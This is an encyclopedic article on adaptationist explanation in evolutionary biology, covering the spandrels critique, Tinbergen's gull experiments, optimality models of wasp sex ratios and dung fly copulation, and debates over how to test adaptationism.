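# Adaptationist explanation in evolutionary biology and the spandrels critique

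## Natural selection, adaptation and the 1979 dispute

In evolutionary biology, an adaptationist explanation accounts for a trait by the advantage for which natural selection favoured it. Tinbergen gives a typical example in *On Adaptive Radiation in Gulls (Tribe Larini)*. Many gulls are white in front and underneath, and some fish flee sooner from a dark bird model passing overhead than from a white one. A pale gull therefore gets closer to its prey before it dives, and a gull that catches more fish can raise more young. Biologists have explained many kinds of traits this way, and since the nineteenth century they have disagreed about how many traits such explanations fit and how much evidence each needs.

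The best-known attack on adaptationist explanation is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the population geneticist Richard Lewontin. They complained that their colleagues accepted adaptive stories too easily and too seldom looked for other kinds of explanation. Readers need a few ideas that both sides share to follow the complaint.

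### The three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Charles Darwin's argument to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. The principles are that individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation), that the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (difference in reproduction), and that offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Natural selection is the change that occurs because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others.

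Natural selection does not require scarcity, though the phrase "struggle for existence" suggests that it does. In Lewontin's minimal case, two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then in three hours the faster strain doubles nine times and multiplies 512-fold, while the slower doubles six times and multiplies 64-fold. If they started in equal numbers, the faster strain has grown from half of the population to eight-ninths of it. Natural selection also does not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, which can be genetic or cultural.

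Unequal survival does not change a population unless the differences are inherited. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. Once the gene reaches the frequency at which these effects balance, survival still differs from person to person, but parents who survive well no longer have children who survive better than average. Selection then holds the gene's frequency steady.

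### Fitness and genetic drift

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant in a given environment. Lewontin describes an experiment that shows why the environment matters. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube and obtained a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor of copying. With the inhibitor present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the inhibitor was present.

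Biologists usually define fitness by the expected number of offspring rather than the number an individual actually leaves, because otherwise "the fitter variant leaves more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. If one of two equally camouflaged gulls dies in a storm and leaves no young, the two were still equally fit. Matthen and Ariew (2002) add that the everyday notion of fitness, an overall competitive advantage that comes from heritable traits, only ranks the variants. To calculate how fast one variant will replace another, biologists need a number, usually the selection coefficient, *s*. A variant with *s* = 0.01 leaves on average 101 offspring for every 100 that its rival leaves.

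Populations also change in ways unrelated to advantage, because reproductive success depends on chance as well as fitness. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants in a finite population. Each generation receives a sample of the previous generation's genes, and a small sample can differ considerably from its source, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give seven heads. Drift is strongest when a few immigrants start a new population.

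Gould and Lewontin point out that two isolated populations can end up with different alleles, or versions of a gene, without any selection, and that drift can even spread the worse of two alleles to every member of a population. How often the worse allele spreads this way depends on the product of the population size *N* and the selection coefficient *s*. It is rare when *Ns* is large and common when *Ns* is about 1 or below. An advantage of one in a thousand is thus reasonably safe in a population of a million, where *Ns* is 1,000, but in a population of a thousand its fate depends largely on chance. This matters for traits such as body shape, which many genes influence, because selection on the whole trait may then act very weakly on each gene.

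Drift also eliminates most favourable mutations while they are still rare. A new mutation with a selective advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, so one with a one per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. Gould and Lewontin conclude that we cannot assume the right mutation will "eventually" arise and spread.

### Adaptation and current utility

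An adaptation is a trait that natural selection spread or maintained because of one of its effects, so calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past. Current utility is the benefit a trait gives now, whatever the reason it arose. The two often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a useful trait may not be an adaptation for its current use. Gould gives an example in *The Pattern of Life's History*: human brains can read and write, which is extremely useful, but people have done so for too short a time for natural selection to have built the brain for it. An adaptation may also bring no benefit once the environment has changed.

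A good fit between an organism and its surroundings does not settle the matter either. Many corals and sponges have shapes well suited to the flow of water around them, and Gould and Lewontin point out that the current itself may produce much of the fit as the animal grows. Genetically identical members of one colony take different shapes in different spots, so a genetic difference cannot explain why each shape suits its place. (The capacity to grow in this flexible way may of course be an adaptation.)

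Selection can also act without making organisms better suited to their environment, a general point Lewontin had already made in *Adaptation* (1978). His example, which the 1979 paper repeats, is a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads through the population, but if food still limits how many young survive, the extra young die. If a predator switches to the now plentiful young, the population may even shrink. The higher egg number is still an adaptation by the historical definition, because selection favoured it for its effect on reproduction. It is not an improvement in the ordinary sense, and some of the later disagreement comes from people switching between these two senses of adaptation.

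### Four questions about one habit

The question "Why does the animal do that?" can mean several things. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, distinguished four: what triggers the behaviour (causation), how it develops in the individual (ontogeny), what it contributes to survival and reproduction (survival value), and how it arose in the history of the species (evolution). Taborsky (2014) notes that Tinbergen thought the classification somewhat illogical, but it has guided research on behaviour ever since. His work on the black-headed gull provides an answer to each question. Soon after a chick hatches, the parent picks up the empty shell, flies off and drops it away from the nest.

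To study what causes gulls to remove eggshells, Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, put dummies of varied colour, shape and size near nests. The gulls carried off objects of every colour, but khaki (the egg's normal ground colour) and white drew the most responses and green very few. Shell-shaped dummies drew more responses than rings of the same colour, and responses fell quickly with distance from the nest. Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, a 1988 essay by Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye, describes a further test that explains why gulls do not throw out chicks that are still hatching. Tinbergen filled open shells with lead to the weight of a chick, and the gulls removed none.

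Shell removal in gulls develops through both instinct and experience. Before they have laid an egg, first-time breeders remove shells that an experimenter places in the nest. But in a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black dummies than other gulls did.

To measure survival value, Tinbergen and colleagues laid out eggs where carrion crows and herring gulls hunted. The predators found white-painted eggs more readily than normal ones, which suggests that the natural colouring gives some protection. An empty shell 15 centimetres away weakened that protection. According to the Stanford account, predators were three times more likely to find and eat eggs with a shell nearby, and the danger shrank as the distance grew. Removing the shell is also risky, because it leaves the brood exposed for up to ten seconds and neighbouring gulls eat wet, newly hatched chicks.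 Tinbergen and colleagues use this risk to explain why the parents delay. Ringed plovers and oystercatchers, which do not nest in colonies, remove their shells much sooner.

Answering the evolutionary question requires comparing species. Tinbergen says that most gulls remove eggshells, though he notes that nobody had yet made a complete survey. The kittiwake is an exception. It nests on narrow cliff ledges that predators can hardly reach, and its chicks are plain silvery grey, without camouflage. Tinbergen also argues that the gulls share a common ancestor, so the kittiwake's ancestors probably removed eggshells and lost the habit when the move to cliffs took away its advantage.

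A biologist who says that the gull removes the shell because it is light and khaki and another who says that it does so because shells attract crows can both be right. An adaptationist explanation connects survival value to evolution by attributing the trait's spread or persistence to a benefit it already had in the past. The experiments with crows measured a present benefit, which alone would establish only current utility. The evidence for the historical claim comes from the kittiwake, which does not face this danger and does not remove its shells.

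### Williams's rule

The American biologist George Williams urged care with that historical claim well before Gould and Lewontin did. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily". He counted an effect as a function only if it was clearly produced by design, meaning natural selection, and not by chance. He also argued that biologists should place an adaptation at the lowest level of organisation the evidence allows, for example by considering a benefit to the individual before a benefit to the group.

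That last clause was the most pressing at the time. Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) recall in *The Elephant and the Spandrel* that Williams worried most about biologists who inferred selection between whole groups without proper evidence. He still held that selection was the only acceptable explanation of an adaptation once somebody had found one. Compton and colleagues also quote a 1991 article in which Williams and the physician Randolph Nesse advised researchers to try to see any biological phenomenon as an aspect of an adaptation. This is compatible with Williams's earlier caution, since researchers can start by looking for an adaptation and still require proper evidence before concluding that they have found one, though in practice the two pieces of advice are in tension.

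### The dispute before 1979

Darwin thought natural selection was the most important cause of evolution, but never the only one. In the last edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), he protested that critics kept ignoring his statement that selection was "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification". He also allowed for the inherited effects of using or not using an organ, the direct action of external conditions, and correlations of growth, by which a change in one part of the body brings changes in others. Gould and Lewontin acknowledge that biologists have since dropped some of these, but they wanted to revive Darwin's openness to several causes, which they call pluralism. They trace the opposite view, that selection is close to all-powerful, to two of Darwin's followers: Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, and the German biologist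 August Weismann.

In the twentieth century, biologists began to treat the disagreement mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* presents the central idea of Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) as the claim that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve. Sewall Wright, whose main paper appeared a year later, thought drift and population structure also mattered. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins (2006), in *Adaptationism*, explain his reasoning. Selection favours whatever is better than its immediate rivals, so a population can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change would increase fitness although a fitter state exists elsewhere. If the population is divided into partly separate groups, random drift may carry one of them through a less fit condition to a point from which selection can push it towards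 the fitter state. On this view, drift sometimes contributes to good design, and biologists have argued ever since about how often this happens. They also disagreed about particular animals. Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard in 1954, and Maxime Lamotte in 1959, published famous rival explanations of shell variation in land snails.

Two developments of the 1960s then pushed the sides further apart. Ecologists began to build what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "strategic" models, which treat a trait as a solution to a problem and identify the best solution. William Hamilton's 1967 work on how parents should divide their investment between sons and daughters is an early example. These models treat selection as the only important cause of the trait, and they met little opposition at first. Meanwhile the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution (1968),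 according to which selection plays little or no role in most of the variation in DNA and protein sequences. His theory was disputed immediately. A biologist could consistently accept both programmes, since one dealt with visible traits such as behaviour and the other with molecules.

The study of behaviour, especially human behaviour, brought the dispute to a head. Edward O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) explained social behaviour in strongly adaptationist terms, and Lewontin became one of its most vocal critics. By Gould's account, the Royal Society of London invited Lewontin to be the only dissenting speaker at a 1978 symposium on adaptation. Lewontin disliked flying, so Gould went in his place and wrote nearly all of their joint paper.

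### The 1979 paper

The title refers to the spandrels of San Marco, the tapering spaces that a builder cannot avoid when setting a dome on arches, and to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that everything exists for the best. Gould and Lewontin charge "the adaptationist programme" with dividing organisms into separate traits and explaining each as the best design for some function. When a part turns out to be less than ideal, they say, the programme's defenders attribute this to a trade-off with other parts, so that selection still explains everything. They accuse biologists of confusing a trait's current utility with the reason it arose, of replacing one failed adaptive story with another, and of accepting stories because they are plausible. They also list what such biologists neglect: genetic drift; traits that change only because growth ties them to other traits; selection that does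 not improve organisms' fit to their environment, and good fit that arises without selection; different but equally good solutions to one problem, where only history explains which one evolved; and parts that arose for structural reasons and became useful later. They recommend instead studying organisms as integrated wholes, whose ancestry, development and basic body plan restrict how they can evolve. They write that Darwin regarded natural selection as the most important evolutionary mechanism, and add in brackets that they do too.

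According to Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins, many biologists, perhaps most, thought the paper caricatured their work. Gould and Lewontin had expected this objection and answered it in the paper. They wrote that their colleagues admitted in principle that drift and the other causes occur, but gave these causes so narrow a scope that they never had to consider them when studying an actual organism.

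## How an optimality model explains a trait

Adaptationist explanation is most convincing when it yields a number that biologists can check. The claim that male dung flies copulate because it produces offspring would fit copulation of any length. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, advises biologists who find such explanations too easy to try a harder problem, such as why the flies copulate for about 35 minutes rather than 5 minutes or two hours. An optimality model addresses such problems by predicting that a trait will be the best available option by some measure of fitness. Biologists then compare the prediction with what the animals do.

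### The parts of a model

To build an optimality model, a biologist starts with a set of options, such as every possible length of copulation or every possible share of sons in a brood. She then chooses the quantity that the best option should maximise. Lifetime reproductive success is rarely measurable, so she usually picks a stand-in that should rise and fall with it, such as eggs fertilised per minute. She also decides which facts to treat as fixed limits, such as how many eggs a mother has or how long a male needs to find a mate. The prediction is the option that maximises the chosen quantity within those limits.

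Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, call a phenotype (an observable trait) optimal relative to a list of alternatives if it gives its bearer higher fitness than any of the alternatives would, so that selection removes them or stops them from invading the population. An alternative that isn't on the list could still give higher fitness.

Choosing the quantity to optimize is hardest when a trait serves several functions. Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Optimization*, give the example of a nerve cell's branches. Short total wiring saves resources, but signals arrive sooner if each branch takes its own direct route. A layout is Pareto optimal if no other layout improves one of these features without worsening the other. Many layouts are Pareto optimal, and which is best depends on how much saving resources matters compared with speed.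 A biologist who set these weights after looking at the cell could call any of these layouts the optimum, so the weights need independent support. They have some, because real cells lie close to the Pareto-optimal set and those with urgent tasks seem to have layouts that favour speed.

### Sons and daughters in a closed patch

Many species produce sons and daughters in roughly equal numbers. Ronald Fisher explained this by pointing out that every child has one father and one mother. If males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female, so parents who produce sons tend to have more grandchildren until the numbers even out. An equal ratio is not the best one for the species. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls telling his students in 1969 that a population with more females would reproduce faster.

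Fisher's argument works if males compete for mates across the whole population, but in 1967 William Hamilton considered animals whose males do not. In many parasitic wasps, one or a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place, the sons mate there with the females that emerge beside them, and the mated females fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. Brothers then compete with one another for few mates, and an extra son may just take matings away from his brothers. Biologists call this local mate competition.

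Suppose that *n* mothers share a patch and lay equal numbers of eggs, and count each mother's eggs as one unit. One mother makes a share *r* of her eggs sons, while each of the others makes a share *s*. She has 1 − *r* daughters. Each of her *r* sons can expect as many mates as there are females per male in the patch. Her fitness is the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons mate with:

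*W* = (1 − *r*) + *r*[(1 − *r*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)] / [*r* + (*n* − 1)*s*]

A daughter who mates with her own brother counts twice, as she should, because both parents of the next brood then carry the mother's genes. The males and females in the patch add up to *n* units, which allows a shorter form:

*W* = 1 − 2*r* + *nr* / [*r* + (*n* − 1)*s*]

A share of sons is stable if no mother can gain by departing from it when all the others keep to it. To find it, differentiate *W* with respect to *r*, which gives −2 + *n*(*n* − 1)*s* / [*r* + (*n* − 1)*s*]². At the stable point everybody does the same, so set *r* equal to *s*. The expression shrinks to −2 + (*n* − 1)/(*ns*), and it equals zero when

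*s* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n*)

When two mothers share a patch, each should produce 25 per cent sons. With five mothers the share rises to 40 per cent, and with ten to 45 per cent. As the number of mothers grows, the share approaches Fisher's one half. For a mother alone in her patch, the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

A numerical example shows why selection moves a population towards this share. Suppose two mothers share each patch and lay 20 eggs each. If every mother lays ten sons and ten daughters, each son finds one mate, and each mother scores 10 + 10 = 20. If a rare mother instead lays five sons and 15 daughters, her patch contains 25 females and 15 males, so each son can expect 1.67 mates, and she scores 15 + 8.3 = 23.3. Her neighbour scores 26.7, because the neighbour has ten sons to mate with the extra females. But almost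 all ordinary mothers share patches with each other and score 20, so the new type spreads. Once every mother lays five sons, each scores 30, and a mother who laid more or fewer sons would score less. With ten sons she would score 26.7, and with two sons 27.4.

Sober calls such a policy by its standard name, an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that if the whole population follows it, no rare alternative can invade. The strategy need not be good for the population. Two mothers who each laid 19 daughters and one son would leave more grandchildren between them than two mothers who each laid five sons, if the two males could mate with all the females. Hamilton's model predicts that they will not do this, because either could gain by adding sons. The model therefore competes with another adaptive explanation, the good of the group, which predicts a different number of sons.

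### What the wasps do

Wasps suit the model because a mother can control the sex of each egg. A fertilised egg becomes a daughter and an unfertilised one a son. (This form of inheritance also calls for a correction. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, so the exact prediction for wasps is slightly below Hamilton's simple formula.)

The direction of the prediction holds in many species. According to West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, females produce a less female-biased brood when more mothers are laying in the same patch. The model assumes that each mother knows the number of mothers, but a real wasp has only an imperfect cue. David Shuker and Stuart West found in 2004 that females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* detect rivals by the eggs the rivals have laid, not by their presence, so a female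 can miscount depending on when she arrives and how fast the others lay.

Fig wasps make a different kind of mistake. Species vary in how well females match the sex ratio of their broods to the number of mothers inside a fig, and West and colleagues, citing a 1987 study by Edward Allen Herre, report that females do worst in situations their species seldom meets. This is good evidence for a history of selection, because selection can refine a response only in conditions that occur. If crowding simply disturbed egg-laying in a way that produced more sons, there would be no reason for accuracy to depend on how often a species had faced each degree of crowding.

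Correctly predicting the direction in which a trait varies is still a weaker result than correctly predicting its value, and an average can match the prediction even when individuals do not. If half the mothers in two-mother patches laid 10 per cent sons and half laid 40 per cent, the average would be the predicted 25 per cent, but no mother would be following the predicted strategy. Sober, drawing on his work with Orzack, complains that sex-ratio researchers often measure only the average and conclude that the animals are optimally adapted.

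Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins avoided this weakness in a 1979 study of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs a burrow or enters an existing one, stocks it with paralysed katydids (insects related to crickets) and lays an egg on them. Entering is more successful when most females dig, because there are plenty of abandoned burrows, but digging is more successful when most enter, because burrows become crowded. At some mixture of the two, they are equally successful. The model also predicts that each female will do both in the right proportion. Because a population could reach the same mixture with some females that always dig and others that always enter, Brockmann had to follow individual wasps to test this prediction. Sober reports that the females of one population behaved as predicted and those of another did not.

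### The dung fly's 36 minutes

In Parker's work on the yellow dung fly, the gap between the model's prediction and the flies' behavior can be measured in minutes. Males gather at fresh cowpats, where females come to lay their eggs. A male copulates with a female, guards her while she lays, and then searches for another. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings, so a male's success depends on how much of that sperm he displaces.

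To measure this, Parker irradiated some males with cobalt-60, which left their sperm able to fertilise eggs, but the eggs did not hatch. When an irradiated male mated first and a normal male second, about 80 per cent of the eggs developed, compared with about 20 per cent in the reverse order. The last male therefore fathers most of the brood, which explains why he stays to guard the female. By interrupting copulations, Parker also found that a male fertilises more eggs the longer he copulates, reaching all of them after about 100 minutes, but that each extra minute adds less than the one before.

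But a male who stays for 100 minutes delays his next mating. Parker found that searching and guarding took 156 minutes on average, and he asked which length of copulation would give the most fertilised eggs per minute over the whole cycle of searching, copulating and guarding. According to the marginal value theorem, a male should stay while another minute with this female adds more fertilised eggs than his average per minute for the whole cycle, and leave when it adds fewer. Sober gives the predicted time as 41 minutes, and *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken 2020) gives it as 42. The observed average was about 36 minutes.

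A rough calculation shows how much those missing minutes reduce a male's rate of fertilisation. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, describe the share of eggs that the last male fertilises after *t* minutes as 1 − e^(−*ct*), where *c* measures how fast he transfers sperm. They put *ct* at about 2.2, which corresponds to 89 per cent of the eggs. For a male who copulates for 36 minutes, *c* is then about 0.061. With 156 minutes of searching and guarding, his rate of fertilisation is proportional to (1 − e^(−*ct*)) / (156 + *t*), which peaks at 42 minutes. At 36 minutes the rate is less than one per cent below its peak, whereas a male who left after five minutes would achieve only 35 per cent of the peak rate, and one who stayed for 100 minutes 84 per cent.

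Any duration between about 35 and 51 minutes comes within one per cent of the best. This helps the model, because a very small disadvantage that Parker left out, such as a slight risk of injury, could explain the whole difference between the predicted and observed durations. It also means that, although the data count strongly against very short and very long copulations, the close fit cannot show that selection has tuned the duration to the minute.

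Sober objects that Parker treated the 156 minutes of searching and guarding as already fixed when copulation time evolved, which Sober knows of no reason to believe. Copulation time may have evolved first, or the three times may have evolved together. In that case several combinations might be equally good, and selection would explain why the flies ended up with one of them but not why they ended up with this one. Sober also points out that Parker reported average copulation times but not how much individual males varied.

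### What a miss can mean

When animals do not behave as a model predicts, the mismatch alone does not show why. The modeller may have measured a cost or a benefit badly, left one out, or chosen the wrong quantity to maximise. The population may still be evolving towards the predicted value. The animal may lack the information it would need, as *Nasonia* does. Or something other than selection, such as genetic drift, may have shaped the trait. Biologists can nearly always think of a reason that fits the mismatch, so the reason needs independent evidence.

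Later work on the dung fly met this standard fairly well. Smaller males transfer sperm more slowly and need more time to find and guard a female. Both facts imply that they should copulate for longer, and Simmons and colleagues report that they do. The first model of this effect assumed that incoming sperm pushes rival sperm straight out of the female's storage organs. The model fitted most males but predicted much longer copulations for the smallest ones than observers recorded. Researchers then examined tissue and traced labelled sperm, and both methods showed that the assumption was false. The male's sperm first enters a separate chamber, and movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. With this mechanism included, the model's predictions came close to the observed durations for males of every natural size.

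The revised model also accurately predicted a relationship that the original had not addressed. Males copulate for longer with larger females, which carry more eggs, and the model predicted both the slope and the intercept of this relationship. When a female has already laid part of her clutch, males copulate for longer if more eggs remain, though the model predicts a slightly too steep line.

Optimality models can also contradict one another. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males make the best use of a whole day and must ration their sperm. The model predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, the opposite of what Simmons and colleagues report. Measurements of the flies favour one of the two models, whereas an adaptationist who required only a plausible story could have accepted either. The measurements do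 not test the models' shared assumption that male flies do the best they can at something.

### The phenotypic gambit

These calculations leave out genetics. Hamilton's model, for example, assumes that a mother who lays 25 per cent sons has descendants who do the same, and that a mother with any other share can appear at any time. In 1984 Grafen named this approach the phenotypic gambit. The modeller proceeds as if each option had its own version of a single gene, offspring inherited that version intact, and mutation had at some time produced every option in the model. It is a gambit because biologists know these assumptions are false of most traits, but accept the risk in return for a model they can solve and test without knowing any of the genes involved.

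Some ways of inheriting a trait prevent the best option from taking over. A single copy of the sickle-cell gene is favoured, for example, but two parents who each have one copy can also have children with two copies or none.

West and colleagues defend the gambit by its results, arguing that biologists could hardly have found explanations that hold across very different organisms if they had insisted on the genetic and physiological details. Close relatedness within a group, for example, favours cooperation in viruses that block a host's immune signals, in bacteria that release molecules to collect iron, and in birds that feed their siblings. These behaviours have different mechanisms, so a model built on the genes behind one would not explain the others. Researchers who use the gambit can still add genetics or mechanism when a question requires it, as the dung fly researchers did with the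 route the sperm takes.

This is a reasonable defence, but it does not show how often the gambit succeeds. West and colleagues cite behavioural ecology textbooks, which collect the cases that worked. Their list of traits that the field can explain quantitatively includes the eight or nine eggs that great tits lay and the 36 minutes that dung flies spend copulating. The original dung fly prediction was about 15 per cent too high. Whether that is a success depends on how large an error would have counted as a failure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises researchers for seldom stating this when they test an adaptive hypothesis.

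### Whether the assumption can fail

Critics of optimality models objected that the models assume what they ought to prove, that organisms are as good as they can be. In a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, the British biologist John Maynard Smith replied that a biologist who tests such a model is testing its particular hypotheses about the options, the quantity maximised, the limits and the way the trait is inherited, not whether nature optimises. On this view, Parker's study could show that male dung flies do not maximise eggs per minute under the limits he measured, but it could not show that dung flies are badly designed.

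John Krebs and Nicholas Davies took a similar line in their 1981 textbook, writing that "we are not testing whether animals are adapted"; they were asking how a given behaviour contributes to fitness. In 1990, Parker and Maynard Smith wanted to dispel the idea that users of optimisation theory must either assume or try to prove that organisms are optimal. Yet Sober also quotes them as writing that "the question is assumed to have an adaptive answer" when biologists ask, for example, why dung flies copulate for 36 minutes. The two remarks are consistent, because a researcher can assume that selection explains a trait without assuming that the trait is the best possible. But Gould and Lewontin were objecting to the assumption that selection explains the trait.

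Maynard Smith was right about single tests. Every prediction depends on several assumptions, and when it fails, logic alone cannot show which one is false. When Uranus departed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. They tried the same solution for Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the calculations, but found no planet, and scientists eventually replaced Newton's theory. Scientists can reasonably keep an assumption after one failed prediction and still give it up after others.

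This defence, however, also prevents successful predictions from supporting the general claim that selection produces the best available traits, because it does not let failed predictions count against that claim. A biologist who cites the sex ratios of wasps as evidence for the claim must also count the digger wasps that did not behave as predicted as evidence against it. Sober makes a weaker claim, that a good fit is evidence that the kind of selection in the model was an important cause of the trait, though perhaps not the only one.

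According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a model's prediction doesn't match the observed trait, biologists who think selection is nearly all-powerful reject the model and build another, on the grounds that our knowledge of nature is always imperfect. Pluralists accept that the mismatch may be evidence against selection itself. If researchers always replaced one failed selective model with another, no result could change their minds. Sober calls this a fault of the researchers and not of their hypothesis. They could still test the hypothesis, as he and Orzack have proposed, by studying many traits and counting how often models based on selection alone gave the right answer. Sober compares adaptationism with phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. No single experiment refuted phrenology, but scientists abandoned it after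 its explanations repeatedly failed.

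## Three claims called adaptationism

Three views go by the name of adaptationism. The first is that selection explains most traits, the second is that the fit between organisms and their surroundings is the greatest problem in biology, and the third is that the best way to begin studying a trait is to look for an adaptation. If models based on selection alone kept failing, biologists would have reason to doubt the first view but could still hold the second or third. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates the three and argues that people have prolonged the debate by using evidence about one as if it settled the others.

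Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. It holds that natural selection is powerful and acts everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation available to it, and that no other cause of evolution is as important. On this view, biologists can predict and explain most of what evolves by considering selection alone.

Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms and their fit to their environments are the big questions in biology, and that selection is the answer to them. On this view, selection is uniquely important even if most evolutionary change has other causes.

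Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers to approach organisms by looking for adaptation and good design. It is not a claim about how often the search will succeed.

None of these claims logically implies another. The philosopher Tim Lewens later extended the list to seven, as the philosopher Rose Novick describes in *One Kind of Adaptationism*. Lewens kept the explanatory claim and divided the empirical one into three: that selection explains most traits, that evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms, and that adaptations always result from selection acting on small variations. The first can be true without the second. If constraints left only poor options, selection might explain every trait by spreading the best of them, and organisms would still be badly designed. Lewens also divided the methodological claim into two. On the weaker version, biologists will correctly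 recognise adaptations only if they begin by assuming that every trait is one. On the stronger version, they need that assumption to find out what any trait is, even one that turns out not to be an adaptation. The seventh claim, optimism about evidence, is that biologists can learn enough to support hypotheses about what traits do and how they arose.

### Whether selection explains most traits

The most striking evidence for the empirical claim is convergent evolution, in which distantly related species come to resemble each other because they live in similar ways. A dolphin is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, but it is shaped like a shark. Godfrey-Smith turns this into the prediction that a species will resemble one with a similar way of life more than it resembles a closer relative with a different one. Nobody expects this to hold for every trait, and the dolphin still has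 a mammal's lungs. Adaptationists and their critics disagree about how many traits it holds for, and comparing species can help settle the question.

A biologist can accept the empirical claim and still reject the methodological advice. Godfrey-Smith tentatively gives George Williams as an example, because Williams's 1966 book favoured explanations by selection but urged caution in calling anything an adaptation. The advice Williams gave with Nesse in 1991 was much closer to the methodological view.

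Orzack and Sober wanted to test the empirical claim. They distinguish three things a biologist might mean by saying that selection explains a trait: that selection played some role, that it was an important cause, or that it is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives open to that population. If a population is so small that drift outweighs a slight advantage, selection plays some role, but a biologist who ignores it predicts the average trait just as well. If the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene, as with the sickle-cell gene, selection is important but cannot give everyone the best combination. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that the third meaning holds for most traits above the molecular level.

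A biologist tests one trait by building a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. Selection is sufficient if adding the omitted factors would not significantly improve the predictions. The model must predict the observed values to within sampling error, and it must fit all individuals equally well, not only on average.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets with the data and analyses needed to check both requirements. One was the work on digger wasps, in which the New Hampshire population passed and the Michigan population did not. The other was Orzack's own work with colleagues on *Nasonia vitripennis*. They bred 12 strains, each descended from a single wild female, and measured the share of sons that females produced when alone, when laying on a host that another wasp had already used, and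 when laying beside different numbers of other females. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but the measured shares differed from the predicted ones, much more in some strains than in others. These results can support the claim that selection matters, but they count against the claim that selection alone is enough to explain the share of sons.

Orzack and Sober thought 40 or 50 studies of this kind might settle the matter. If 45 out of 50 traits proved locally optimal, they would call adaptationism correct, and they hoped for a result within about ten years. Zhang (2022) observes in *Empirical adaptationism revisited* that 28 years later nobody had carried out the test. One reason may be that few biologists need the answer. Potochnik writes in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that they seldom use an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence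 on a trait. More often they claim only that the model correctly represents selection's role.

### Objections to the test

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment first published in 1996, call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". According to Godfrey-Smith, one of their objections is that the test favours selection. Suppose a model containing only drift fits the data as well as a model containing only selection. Under Orzack and Sober's main rule, the trait would count as a success for adaptationism, though the result supports the rival view equally well. Orzack and Sober say elsewhere in their paper that such a tie calls for more evidence, but they did not include this in the rule. Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing the selection model with equally complex models of other causes. This removes the bias and avoids rewarding a model merely for having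 more adjustable parts.

Brandon and Rausher also object to using models that predict optimal traits to test how important selection is, because optimality and the importance of selection are separate matters. In a population of digger wasps, for example, some females might always dig burrows and others always enter existing ones, in the proportions at which both do equally well. Selection alone may be maintaining those proportions. Orzack and Sober would count this case against adaptationism, because individuals do not each follow the best mixed strategy. Godfrey-Smith would not, and his version of the empirical claim is more reasonable here because it concerns the power of selection rather than whether each wasp behaves optimally.

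Their third objection concerns how far back a model should go. Zhang illustrates it with a population that has three variants of a trait. Drift eliminates the fittest variant while it is still rare, and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection fully explains the outcome if the model starts after the loss, but not if it starts before. Brandon and Rausher propose starting the model when all the relevant variants exist.

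Zhang accepts this for a single trait but thinks it makes the results for different traits impossible to add up. In a laboratory experiment, one population of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Researchers noticed this in 2003, so a model of that trait covers less than twenty years. A model of how the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, came to see a narrow band of dim light would cover about 200 million years. Zhang argues that these results should not count equally. But Orzack and Sober's thesis is about what proportion of traits selection explains, and a proportion can count each trait equally, whatever its age. The objection applies more strongly to attempts to measure how much selection has contributed to evolution as a whole.

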